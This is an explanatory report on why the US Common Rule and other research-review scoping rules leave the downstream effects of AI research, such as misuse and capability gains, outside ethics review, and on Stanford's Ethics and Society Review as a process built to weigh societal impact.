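# Scoping rules that exclude downstream consequences from AI research review

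## What a scoping rule is and which effects are at issue

Universities, funders, conferences, companies and governments all review research, each under rules about which projects and harms it may consider. Under these rules, a survey of 200 people often needs approval from an ethics committee before it starts, while a new method for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems that makes every later model stronger may need no approval.

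*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) surveyed researchers in language technology about the possible misuse of their work. The University of Copenhagen's ethics board approved the survey, an anonymous online form that 48 of the 256 participants completed. The University of Nottingham's one-page guide for sociologists, *Does my research need ethical approval…?* (2023), also lists surveys among the work that needs review, but it exempts theoretical research and research on public datasets. A new training method usually consists of mathematics and code that its inventors test on existing datasets, so it would go ahead without review under a rule like Nottingham's.

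Whether a study involves human subjects does not always determine whether it needs ethics review. The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on human-subjects research, exempts many surveys, such as those in which respondents can't readily be identified from the researcher's records (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2021). Marymount University requires ethics review of any research that uses AI, even without human subjects, although most such projects may then qualify for an exemption, according to a notice on its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* page.

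### Review and its scope

Research review is any process in which someone other than the researchers examines a project or its results and can influence whether and how the work proceeds. The most familiar reviewer is the research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. These committees have been able to reject proposals since the 1960s, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a British study of ethics review for AI. They grew out of medicine, and their principles still assume a relationship between a researcher and an identifiable human subject.

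A scoping rule determines which research, or which harms of research, a reviewer may consider. A rule can settle one of these without settling the other. Marymount's notice brings more projects before the board but leaves open which harms the board may weigh. Policies at British universities can name a harm without ensuring that the projects that cause it are reviewed. Gold and Purves (2026), in *Pushing the Limits*, looked for the research ethics policies of 24 research-intensive universities and found 22. Most of these policies frame ethical risk around human participants and their data. Thirteen mention the environment, but such policies rarely specify how much environmental harm would bring a project within their scope. A project that uses a great deal of computing power but no human data can therefore escape review even under a policy that mentions the environment. Gold and Purves borrow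 the term "purview weakness" for this.

Research can harm people in two ways. Conduct risk is harm caused by carrying out the research, for example to participants or laboratory staff. A downstream effect is a consequence of other people using the results, methods or products of the research. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on human-research protections, drew a similar distinction in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), which considers people who are exposed to a study without being its subjects. In one of its examples, a participant in a vaccine trial might infect a partner or a relative. That is a conduct risk, although the person infected never enrolled. Stigma that falls on a community because of a study's published conclusions is a downstream effect. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds research integrity, meaning honest and reproducible work,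 as a separate concern, which ethics committees mostly leave to peer reviewers.

### Knowledge diffusion and capability advancement

Two downstream effects matter most for AI research, and they work differently.

Knowledge diffusion is the spread of findings or methods to people who did not produce them, including people who would misuse them. In 2017 researchers claimed that an algorithm they had built could recognise sexual orientation from photographs of faces, using pictures of people who were out on social media. PRIM&R's *AI and the "downstream" risks of research*, a post from a US association for research-ethics professionals, describes critics' fears about what governments that persecute gay people might do with such a tool. The people at risk in that scenario had no contact with the study and would be harmed because someone else learned from it.

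Diffusion also helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out factors that decide whether attackers or defenders gain more from a publication. These include whether adequate defensive measures exist and whether people outside the scientific community would have discovered the same thing on their own. Publishing a software flaw often favours defence because the maker can repair it, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research.

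Capability advancement is the contribution of a piece of research to making AI systems in general more powerful, or powerful sooner. It can occur without malicious use. Kaffee and colleagues define dual use as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent, so a general gain in efficiency falls outside that definition even if it turns out to matter more than any single misuse. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a paper on catastrophic risks from AI, calls this effect "capabilities externalities" and includes a questionnaire with a question on whether the work improves or facilitates research towards general abilities, such as reasoning and planning, or towards efficiency and scalability.

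The standard example is the Transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 36 innovations used in two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, back to the papers that introduced them. The Transformer came from modest experiments, in which its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight graphics processors.

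*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much the Transformer design improved training efficiency. It measures improvement as compute-equivalent gain, where "compute" is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. If an old method needs C operations to reach a certain performance and a new method needs C/f(C), the gain at that scale is f(C), which may differ from one scale to another. The researchers trained small Transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that preceded them, and extrapolated the results to the amounts of compute used in 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM. The switch to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Because the gains multiply, their shares are calculated with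 logarithms. Together, the two changes account for log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360), or about 88%, of the estimated progress. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial model, so the 2023 figures rest on a long extrapolation. The gain also grew with scale, so developers with the most computing power benefited most.

A published training method both spreads AI capabilities and advances them. An unpublished one can still advance capabilities inside the company that holds it, so a reviewer who controls only publication can limit the spread of capabilities without preventing their advance.

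### What scoping rules cut on

Scoping rules differ in the feature they use to separate what counts from what does not. Six such features recur in research policy.

| Feature | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | An ethics board protects the people a study enrols or identifies, and strangers fall outside its core duty. |
| Causal route: conduct or application | The Common Rule tells US boards to leave aside the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. |
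| Form of the output: material or information | US pathogen policy covers laboratory work and exempts purely computational work. |
| Stage: before or after release | A committee approves a project at the planning stage and does not look again when the results are ready. |
| Counterfactual test | A company counts only the help its model gives an attacker beyond what a web search would give. |
| Minimum severity or probability | SACHRP advises boards to review risks to non-subjects only when these exceed minimal risk. |

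The features are easy to confuse, especially who bears the harm and the causal route by which it occurs. A relative who catches a virus from a trial participant is not a subject, so a rule about who bears the harm may exclude that person, but a rule about causal route would not, because the infection comes from the conduct of the trial. *ESR* (2021), a Stanford paper on reviewing AI research, emphasizes who is harmed, noting that US rules for ethics boards address risks to human subjects and leave out risks to human society. The boards also face a restriction on causal route, so protecting more people would not by itself allow them to consider a training method's effects on the world.

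Exemptions can remove a project from review before any question about its effects comes up. Language models train on text written by people, some of them identifiable, who might in principle count as human subjects. The Common Rule exempts much secondary use of such material, including identifiable information that is publicly available. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) concludes that these exemptions could cover much AI research, and adds that much of this research complies with the rules without necessarily protecting participants well.

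Timing matters because, as Kaffee and colleagues observe, potential harms often become clearer once researchers have produced something. Yet their respondents mostly discussed misuse while choosing a project or writing it up, and less after submitting the paper. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends a second review of high-risk work at publication.

The counterfactual test counts only the harm that would not have happened without the research or model under review. It is the most demanding rule for a reviewer to apply. If one laboratory finds a more efficient training method that a rival would have found six months later, the first laboratory is responsible under this test for six months of faster progress, not for everything the method makes possible afterwards. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility for one project, but if every laboratory reasons the same way, each can count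 its own contribution as small while the total remains large.

One minimum threshold is the Common Rule's standard of minimal risk, which means that the probability and magnitude of the expected harm do not exceed those of daily life or routine examinations. This standard suits a blood test or a questionnaire, but it gives little guidance on a very unlikely but very large harm, because the low probability suggests minimal risk and the large magnitude suggests the opposite.

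### Three conditions

A common charge against these exclusions is that they blind research review to the largest risks. For the charge to justify a wider scope, three conditions have to hold:

1. The largest risks run through the excluded routes.
2. No other regime catches them.
3. Reviewers could judge them well enough to improve decisions.

**The size of the excluded risks.** A rule confined to the conduct of research would miss little if the gravest harms came from that conduct, as they did in the medical abuses that gave rise to ethics committees. One argument that AI research is different is that a survey can hurt its respondents, whereas a training method can affect everyone who encounters the models built with it. But a widely used method may still contribute little to the total effect. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model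 Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, greater training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. Progress in methods shared across the field made compute 7.5 times as effective over the period, while the compute behind the top models grew roughly 5,000-fold. On these figures, buying more chips matters more than the typical paper, and research ethics committees do not review chip purchases.

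The period is short, though, and it starts five years after the Transformer appeared, so the analysis cannot attribute to that design the progress it made possible. Gundlach and colleagues cover a longer span and find that a very small number of ideas produced most of the progress. Mertens and colleagues also find that methods matter much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score on a standard test fell 50-fold. For misuse by people with small budgets, that decline matters more than the top score.

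An exclusion may simply mean that another body is responsible for the risk. SACHRP would let ethics boards rely on other expert bodies that have the authority to manage a risk, much as a hospital board can leave infection control to the infection-control office. Elisa Hurley, writing as executive director of PRIM&R, says that downstream risk is generally tolerated but cites US oversight of dual-use research as an exception. Dual-use research is done for a legitimate purpose, but its results could also cause harm. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 workshop on ethics review at Oxford, where participants thought that committees at funding bodies and data banks might be better places to assess broad effects on society. If such bodies do this work, assigning it to ethics boards as well would only duplicate it.

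*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) reports that computing has no well-established process for dealing with downstream harms. Kerasidou and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act does not directly cover scientific research. When Kaffee and colleagues asked in a survey about preventing misuse, the most common answer, given by 31.8% of respondents, was that they took no steps, though a sample of 48 self-selected people is weak evidence about a whole field.

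A risk can be large and unguarded, yet impossible for any committee to recognise in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute considers wider misuses hard for a single committee to predict, and the Oxford participants could turn many of their concerns into recommendations but found effects on society harder to act on. SACHRP suggests grading risks to people who are not research subjects by probability, magnitude, foreseeability and causal proximity. A reviewer of the 2017 Transformer paper might have rated the possible magnitude high, but the harms would have been hard to foresee and many steps removed from a paper about machine translation.

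The size of an experiment is also a weak indicator of its downstream effects. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which many university groups can obtain. Barnett chose the 36 in hindsight, from methods that leading developers had already adopted. A reviewer without that hindsight would have had to pick them out from a very large number of papers, since the Ada Lovelace Institute reports that more than 34,000 AI papers appeared on a single open-access archive in 2020.

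The third condition requires that review lead to better decisions than no review, after allowing for the useful and defensive work it would delay, but it doesn't require accurate forecasts. If reviewers could do no better than chance, a wider scope would slow harmless and harmful projects alike. The excluded risks would be as large as before, and reducing them would require other measures, such as limits on computing power or rules on how companies deploy their models.

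## The US research ethics rule on long-range effects

Under the Common Rule, US ethics boards weighing the risks of a study "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". This wording has hardly changed since 1981. Critics of how boards handle AI blame it for keeping effects on society out of review, but most AI projects leave the review system before a board would apply it.

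### The wording

The sentence belongs to paragraph 46.111(a)(2), which sets out how an IRB weighs risks against benefits. The National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* reproduces the paragraph alongside its earlier versions. A board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits the subjects can expect and to the importance of the knowledge likely to result. It should count only risks and benefits that come from the research, not those of any treatment the subjects would have received anyway. It should not count long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as "the possible effects of the research on public policy", among the research risks for which it is responsible.

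The regulation does not define "long-range". The term ordinarily suggests a long delay, but the regulation's example, effects on public policy, can include harms that occur soon after a study. Suppose a study finds that a job-training scheme does not work, and a legislature closes the scheme a few months later. The closure quickly harms the people who lose their places, but this harm lies outside the board's remit because someone outside the study acted on the findings. On this reading, the exclusion would cover misuse of an AI method even on the day after publication. A stricter reader could reply that such an immediate and predictable harm is not long-range, and the paragraph containing the exclusion does not rule out that interpretation.

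The policy example also describes a harm that comes through a political process, where opponents can dispute the findings before anyone acts on them. Anyone who has a trained model can run it without such a debate. The sentence covers tools as well as findings, because the policy example is only an illustration. But the case for leaving the harm to other institutions is weaker when no legislature or agency has to act before someone uses the result.

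The paragraph treats good and bad uses of knowledge differently. The board asks whether the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge, taken together. Knowledge is usually important because of what people can do with it, so its importance can include benefits to patients, companies and governments that had no part in the study. If other people use the same knowledge to do harm, that harm does not count as a risk to subjects. Two studies with the same risks, benefits to subjects and importance would get the same answer even if the results of one were also useful to a police state. SACHRP, the health department's advisory committee, points out a similar imbalance in the informed consent rules. Researchers must tell subjects about expected benefits to the subjects or to others, but only about risks to the subjects.

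One way around the imbalance is to assign less importance to the knowledge a study would produce. A reader who replied to Elisa Hurley's post for PRIM&R argued that this importance can be negative, so a board should subtract foreseeable harms, such as imprisonment or discrimination, from the benefits. The rule's wording leaves some room for this because it only stops a board from counting long-range effects as risks, though the health department's 1981 explanation leaves less room.

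### From the National Commission to the final rule

The imbalance predates the exclusion, since the 1974 regulation already required a committee to compare the risks to the subject with the benefit to the subject and the importance of the knowledge, but did not mention long-range effects. Williams recounts in *Federal Protection for Human Research Subjects*, a Congressional Research Service analysis, that the regulation followed cases of harm to research subjects, including the US Public Health Service's syphilis study at Tuskegee.

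In July 1974 Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research and asked it to study institutional review boards (IRBs). According to the preamble to the US health department's final rule (HHS, 1981), the Commission surveyed board members, investigators and research subjects at 61 institutions and held three public hearings. Its recommendations on IRBs, published in November 1978, included the exclusion of long-range effects.

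The Commission gave boards the job of protecting subjects and wanted them to count only the risks and benefits of conducting the research. One long-range effect it mentioned was the influence of research on public policy towards part of the population, which is close to what later writers call group harm. The Commission thought such effects might bear on an institution's own policy decision about whether to approve the research, but it left institutions to choose whether to consider them. The board could advise the institution's authorities about these effects.

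HEW (1979), the predecessor of the health department (HHS), responded to the Commission with a proposed regulation on 14 August 1979. The National Academies' version of the proposal excludes "possible effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". It omits the word "long-range", so the exclusion would have covered immediate effects too. HHS's later account of the proposal includes the word.

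The Commission's report and the proposal drew more than 500 comments. Over a third of the commenters wrote about the requirements for review and approval, but HHS reported that very few of them discussed long-range effects. A few found the exclusion unclear and wanted HHS to delete it. A few others supported the proposed weighing of risks and benefits and agreed that boards should not consider long-range effects. The preamble records no further argument from either side.

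HHS replied in one sentence, advising boards to consider only risks and benefits "that may result from the conduct of the research" and not possible long-range effects on public policy. This restated the exclusion without giving a reason for it, such as that boards lacked the expertise, that the effects were too hard to predict or that another body would deal with them. HHS did say that it had clarified the requirement to weigh risks and benefits because the comments showed confusion. If the National Academies' text of the proposal is accurate, HHS added both "long-range" and the policy example at this point.

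Because the reply covers benefits as well as risks, it weakens the argument that a board may subtract long-range harm from the benefits. The reply also fits badly with the regulation, under which a board still counts the importance of the knowledge a study produces in its favor. Much of that importance lies in long-range effects.

The comments that raised academic freedom concerned other provisions. HEW had proposed requiring board review of nearly all human-subjects research at institutions that received its funds for such research, regardless of who funded the particular study. Some commentators called this an intrusion on academic freedom. Some also thought it would violate the First Amendment as a prior restraint, a restriction on expression before it takes place. One group made a similar constitutional objection to the failure to exempt all social science. Other commentators said academic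 freedom would suffer if boards had to judge whether a study's methods suited its aims or whether it selected subjects equitably.

HHS dropped the extension to research it did not fund, partly because its lawyers found no clear mandate for it in the statute. It also withdrew the requirement to judge scientific methods, reasoning that peer review and similar mechanisms already did this. It kept the requirement on equitable selection. None of these objections concerned long-range effects, so they are poor evidence of why the exclusion exists.

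Doerr and Meeder (2022), in *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm*, looked for the missing reason in the Commission's reports and in interviews with its members. They suggest that the exclusion may reflect researchers' fears that boards would block vital research out of concern for the public good. They quote Albert Jonsen, a member of the Commission, who warned of a "slippery slope" if "the justification for research becomes a community good", but they acknowledge that he was talking about the principle of justice and not about the exclusion. Jonsen also seems to have had a different worry from the one they suggest, because he objected to using the good of the community to justify research, which might excuse harm to subjects, and not to using it to block research.

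Other federal departments and agencies, including Agriculture, Energy and NASA, adopted the same policy in June 1991 (Federal Register, 1991) and kept the exclusion. It remained in the rule after the January 2017 revision. The sentence Doerr and Meeder quote from the current rule matches the 1981 version, except that "e.g." has replaced "for example".

### Why most AI projects never reach the exclusion

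A board weighs risks only if a project falls within its jurisdiction, and an AI project can fall outside it for several reasons.

The Common Rule covers research on human beings that a participating federal agency funds or conducts, so a company that trains a model with its own money is generally outside it. The extension that HHS abandoned in 1981 would have covered a university's privately funded studies, but not those of a company without federal research grants. Many institutions have since chosen to apply the rule to all their research. Doerr and Meeder report that changes to the rule in January 2019 made it unclear whether institutions could still formally make that commitment. They add that states such as Maryland and New York responded by requiring research institutions to follow the rule whatever the source of funding. The Food and Drug Administration has its own regulations for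 the research it oversees, and Hurley notes in an earlier post for PRIM&R that they contain the same exclusion of long-range effects.

The project must also count as research, which the regulation defines as a systematic investigation that aims to produce or add to "generalizable knowledge". Some people argue that collecting data only to train or validate an algorithm does not meet this definition. SACHRP accepts the argument only if the algorithm will never be used beyond its original dataset. It compares an algorithm meant for wider use to a new diagnostic test, which developers also have to build with data from part of the population, and wants the same degree of oversight for both.

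The definition of a human subject excludes much more AI work from review. A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher gathers information through intervention or interaction, or handles identifiable private information. Research on hospital records without identifiers often involves no human subjects, and neither does a mathematical change to a training algorithm. The latest revision widened the definition to include identifiable private information that researchers generate, for example by combining datasets that identify no one on their own.

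SACHRP considered whether the definition might be narrower still. A researcher who collects faces from websites to describe human faces in general might say that the images are not "about" the people in them. SACHRP rejected adding a test on this point. It thought the drafters did not intend boards to ask whether information is "about" a person in this sense, and that asking would needlessly complicate decisions about exemptions.

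Even when the people in a dataset count as subjects, an exemption may apply. The current exemption for secondary use covers publicly available information and information that researchers record in a form that does not readily reveal who the subjects are. In the same 1981 rule as the exclusion, HHS included an earlier version that exempted research on existing records and specimens if the sources were public or if the researcher recorded the information without identifiers. Fewer than 20 commentators discussed it, and HHS reasoned that other laws protected privacy well enough. A researcher in 1981 might have used the exemption for court files or printed directories, but today it can cover text and images that a program collects from millions of web pages. SACHRP doubts that removing names still protects people when researchers can combine datasets.

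The projects that remain would probably get a light review. SACHRP expects boards to class them as minimal risk, because data collection has become a normal part of daily life. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since the more data companies collect about people, the less risky research on such data appears. A minimal-risk project can go through expedited review, in which one or more experienced members act for the whole board, and SACHRP thinks the board would very likely also waive informed consent. The exclusion matters only at this stage, and SACHRP believes most boards would read it as preventing them from protecting groups against profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias.

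Deleting the exclusion would therefore do little about advances in AI capability. For example, a private laboratory might test a better network design on public text. The laboratory has no federal funding, the design contains no information about anyone, and any personal information in the text is probably exempt because it is public. To bring such work before a board, the government would have to change which projects the Common Rule covers as well as which harms boards may weigh.

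### The photograph study

The exclusion has more effect on research that uses data about people, such as the 2017 study of faces and sexual orientation. The 1981 wording on existing data still applied then, so a project like this could have qualified for exemption if its social media photographs were publicly available, even though a face can identify a person.

If a board did give such a study a full review, it could ask whether people who posted photographs would have expected this use of them. It could also ask how securely the researchers would store a file linking faces to sexual orientation, and whether a leak might cause someone to lose a job or expose them to violence. These conduct risks fall on the study's subjects. The board could also count important knowledge in the study's favor, such as a warning that ordinary photographs may reveal more than people intend.

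If a government used the tool to persecute gay people, as critics feared, it would be applying the knowledge gained, so the board should leave that harm out. This holds even if the victim is a research subject whose photographs helped train the algorithm, because the harm would come from a later use of the method, not from taking part in the study.

If the method works, both the public and persecutors learn of a threat to the public's privacy. Under the rule, the board may count the public's knowledge as a benefit but is not allowed to count the persecutors' knowledge as a risk.

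Without the exclusion, the board would still have had to make hard judgments about whether the algorithm would work on people unlike those in the training data, and whether a determined government could have built one without the paper. Doubts about the science would not have ruled out serious harm, because even an inaccurate algorithm might cause it if officials believed the results.

### Group harm and the case for a narrow remit

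Critics of the exclusion are mostly concerned about group harm, which is harm to people because of a characteristic they share. A common example is an algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Its designers used past health care spending as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Doerr and Meeder cite an estimate by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues that correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

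The harm in this case was large and could reach people whose records the designers never used. But Obermeyer's team found the bias when the tool was already in wide use. To catch the bias during development, a review board would have had to notice that spending was a poor measure of need, and the example doesn't show whether boards would.

Hurley argues that AI makes the exclusion harder to defend because models trained on past data tend to reproduce past inequalities, and their workings are often too opaque for people to find and correct the fault. Hurley also argues that taxpayers support research expecting it to serve the public good, and that academic freedom is compatible with asking scientists to take some responsibility for how others use their work. The points about inequality and opacity are good reasons to worry about biased decisions, but they apply less to a training method whose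 main effect is to make every later model more capable.

Boards may already differ in how they apply the exclusion. Doerr and Meeder describe some professionals who treat it as absolute and others who think "should not" is weaker than "cannot" and permits some attention to long-range effects. The second reading has some support, because the same section uses "shall" when it requires a board to make its findings. But Doerr and Meeder rely on their own experience and conversations with colleagues, and they recommend surveying IRBs because so little is known about what boards do in practice. They would let boards consider group harm without stopping every project that might cause it, and they expect the harm to outweigh the benefit only rarely.

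One argument for a narrow remit is that Congress required institutions to set up boards to protect the rights of human research subjects, and a board that spends its time on social forecasts has less time for subjects. Another is that boards may lack the expertise to make such forecasts. Before the 1981 rule, many commentators argued that boards lacked the expertise to judge scientific merit, and HHS withdrew the requirement that they assess a study's methods. A board may have as few as five members, and predicting how society will use a discovery is usually harder than judging whether an experiment suits its purpose.

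Members would also disagree about what counts as harm. A comment on Hurley's post describes a PRIM&R meeting where it became clear that some IRB staff would consider research supporting gun control harmful. Other staff would presumably say the same of research against it. A board that could reject a study for its likely effect on policy could suppress findings its members disliked, and the policy example in the exclusion guards against this.

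These are strong reasons for IRBs not to make the decision, but they leave open whether someone else should. The Commission expected that institutions might consider wider effects, and under the 1981 rule an institution may still refuse research that its board has approved. However, the exclusion does not require institutions to consider those effects, and HHS left the Commission's suggestion that boards advise on them out of the paragraph on risks and benefits.

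In October 2022, SACHRP recommended that the government take on more of this work. It argued that many foreseeable harms extend beyond any one institution, and that leaving them to institutions would protect some groups better than others. It cited genomic research at Arizona State University on samples from members of the Havasupai Tribe, which raised concerns about harm to the group and respect for its norms. Tribes are sovereign and can adapt the Common Rule to their own communities, a power most other groups lack.

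SACHRP therefore recommends that the health department consult affected groups before issuing formal guidance on funding. The department would consider predictable benefits and harms to groups when deciding whether to fund projects that use AI "or that refine AI methods and algorithms". The guidance could cover some work on training methods that no IRB would review, if its effects on groups were predictable. It would not apply to research that companies fund themselves. Stanford University had already done something similar on a smaller scale by requiring a review of effects on society as a condition of funding for AI research.

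## Reviews built to count effects on society

Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to cover harms that IRBs leave out, citing the Common Rule's exclusion of long-range effects. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' interview with the founders, *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein says the idea came from an email about a rejected grant, in which the philosopher Debra Satz pointed out this gap.

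The European Union and China also review research for its effects on society. All three review systems can cover projects without human subjects, and their scope includes some of the harm that later users might do. None includes a direct question to applicants about whether their work would make AI systems in general more powerful.

### How Stanford's review works

The ESR's authority over research comes solely through grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which releases the money only after the review is complete. The *ESR* paper explains that most AI research at Stanford proceeds without IRB review, but researchers there often seek funding. Review at the proposal stage also comes before they have chosen their data, models and evaluation methods.

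Applicants first write a statement of about one page. The template, Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, suggests three parts for each risk: a description, a principle that researchers in the field should follow to reduce it, and a feature of the proposed design that applies the principle. In one example, an employer or an authoritarian government might use a new sensing algorithm for surveillance. The principle is that the people being observed should have control, so the researchers commit to running the algorithm on the user's device and keeping the data there.

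Stanford asks applicants to consider what happens after their work leaves the laboratory and companies they don't control start selling it. It also tells them to leave out anything an IRB would handle, such as participants' privacy or pay. The ESR's scope is therefore nearly the reverse of the Common Rule's, since it includes downstream effects and excludes risks from conducting the research. In the first year, 14 of the 35 statements for small grants still raised IRB issues.

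HAI judges academic merit first and sends only the proposals it wants to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panel members read each proposal, including one who knows the broad field and one who brings a different perspective. The first panels drew on nine departments, among them computer science, medicine, history and anthropology. Each reader rates the level of concern from 1 to 5 and writes comments. The panel meets to discuss the hardest cases and decides which teams must respond before it will recommend funding. Every team receives the comments, but those not required to respond can go ahead.

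The exchange between the panel and the researchers takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page. The researchers add their replies and any new commitments to their original statement, and the panel sends its recommendation to the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The panel can delay a grant and advise against it, but cannot refuse it. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's leadership makes the final decision.

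In early versions of the process, applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The founders wanted applicants to reduce risks instead, so they added a requirement to describe mitigation. Applicants can no longer dismiss a risk by calling it unlikely, but the requirement may also steer them towards risks they can mitigate.

### The first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, or 39% of the total. Three seed teams went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41 projects because it judged that each had an appropriate plan for its risks.

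At least one panel member wanted to veto several projects, but the panel rejected none. This could mean that every plan was good enough or that the panel was lenient. It is hard to tell which, because the panel aimed to improve proposals and treated rejection as a last resort.

One case in the paper shows what the panel accepted. A team proposed a device for sensing stress at work and acknowledged that oppressive employers might use it to monitor staff. The panel asked for specific design features to reduce the risk. The team's reply dealt with data protection but not with what would happen after someone commercialised the device. The researchers eventually promised to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project, and the panel agreed to recommend funding. That promise might influence other engineers, but it would not bind a company that built its own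 version.

The other team was developing AI models to analyse remote sensing data for environmental purposes. It conceded that authoritarian states might use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that such states could already collect the data to train their own, so the project added little risk. Panel members objected that this counterfactual argument assumed malicious users would find other datasets more attractive, and suggested that the team gather evidence on the surveillance people in each area already faced. They did not require a reply, so the project went ahead without resolving the question.

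The researchers who evaluated the ESR sorted the risks in the seed proposals into 14 kinds. The six most common are listed below, with the number of the 35 proposals in which the applicants or the panel raised each one.

| Kind of risk | Applicants | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Issues that belong to an IRB | 14 | 6 |
| Missing perspectives in design and deployment | 13 | 8 |
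| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

On 26 of the 35 proposals, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. This is better evidence of the panel's value than the absence of refusals. The panel was less helpful with what to do next. It offered specific mitigation strategies in only six cases, and one medical researcher complained that it had not helped the team decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

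### What the survey can show

The evaluators also surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants, and researchers from 23 of the 35 projects responded. Of these, 58% said the ESR had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval: 37% to 77%), as did 67% of those the panel had asked to respond. All respondents said they would submit to the ESR again, although 37% of those who had not gone through a further round would do so only if HAI required it.

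Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could identify a specific part of their research that they had changed, and two of them described significant changes. One engineering team was considering making privacy its main research question and using its original application to buildings as an example. Six other researchers expected the review to shape projects that had barely begun. Five reported no effect on their design, and the last said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

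These answers show that many researchers saw the process as more than a formality, but the evaluators could not tell how many designs would have changed without it, because they had no comparison group and no record of the researchers' earlier attitudes. Some participants had applied to the programme partly because of the ESR, so they may have been unusually receptive. All had a reason to be polite about a process that had recently controlled their funding. A stronger test would have independent readers compare the original and final designs without knowing which was which, and would include similar projects that had no review.

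Even a proven change in design would not show that anyone was safer as a result, and the survey came too early to measure that. Its closest question was whether the ESR had made public criticism of the project less likely, and 73% agreed that it had. Avoiding criticism benefits the researchers and the university, but it does not necessarily mean avoiding harm.

Respondents generally supported giving the panel the power to reject proposals. In the interviews, engineers were more hesitant. One feared that funding would come to depend on a combined score for scientific merit and social good. Another thought that ethical concerns about a project's outcome could make it more important to study. A medical researcher questioned how much authority the panel should have if it faced no consequences when a project it approved turned out to be harmful.

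### Later results and adoption

Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a submission to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US funder of academic research, that the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals for over $67 million in research funding by November 2024. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, dual use (deliberate misuse) in 61% and the worsening of inequalities in 60%. In the first year, dual use came up in at most 51% of the seed proposals, and that upper limit assumes the applicants and the panel never raised it on the same proposal. More capable AI may explain part of the increase, but Stanford had also begun giving applicants a list of common risks that included dual use, which would prompt more of them to mention it.

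The submission describes what happens when mitigation falls short of the risk, but does not give how many such cases there were or repeat the survey on influence. Its most informative example is a project to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. After reading the sample risks in the template, the researchers realised that someone could use their algorithm to find poisons. They promised to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool. The panel wanted more, so they consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate.

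The researchers then returned to the ESR voluntarily, which led the ESR to develop a framework on the misuse of AI in biomedicine. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the framework in November 2024. It includes protocols for stopping a project when the potential risks exceed the benefits, according to an article by Hadly for Stanford HAI. The review identified a serious potential misuse before the tool existed, although the panel had no ready answer to it.

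The panel has also taken one-off requests to review Stanford projects outside the HAI grant process, and its staff have begun to extend it to other areas of engineering and technology at the university, The Stanford Daily reported. The founders hoped other universities would copy it. There may well be a need for such panels, since Kaffee and colleagues found that only 37.5% of their respondents felt positive about their institution's support for preventing misuse.

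Other universities have tried lighter arrangements. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) cites Northeastern, Pittsburgh and Utah as examples of institutions with pools of experts who can advise researchers. Consulting these experts is optional, whereas the ESR covers every team that HAI wants to fund. The ESR's leaders proposed a much larger change in their 2024 submission. Applicants to the NSF already describe how their work might benefit society, and under the proposal they would also describe how it might do harm, with reviewers assessing both.

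### Capability advancement under the ESR

The ESR can review projects that an IRB would rarely see. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each. It still requires an ESR statement, and the panel's recommendation is one of the selection criteria. The institute's priorities include new methods for self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data. Large language models learn mainly this way, so an applicant could propose a training method that makes later models more capable.

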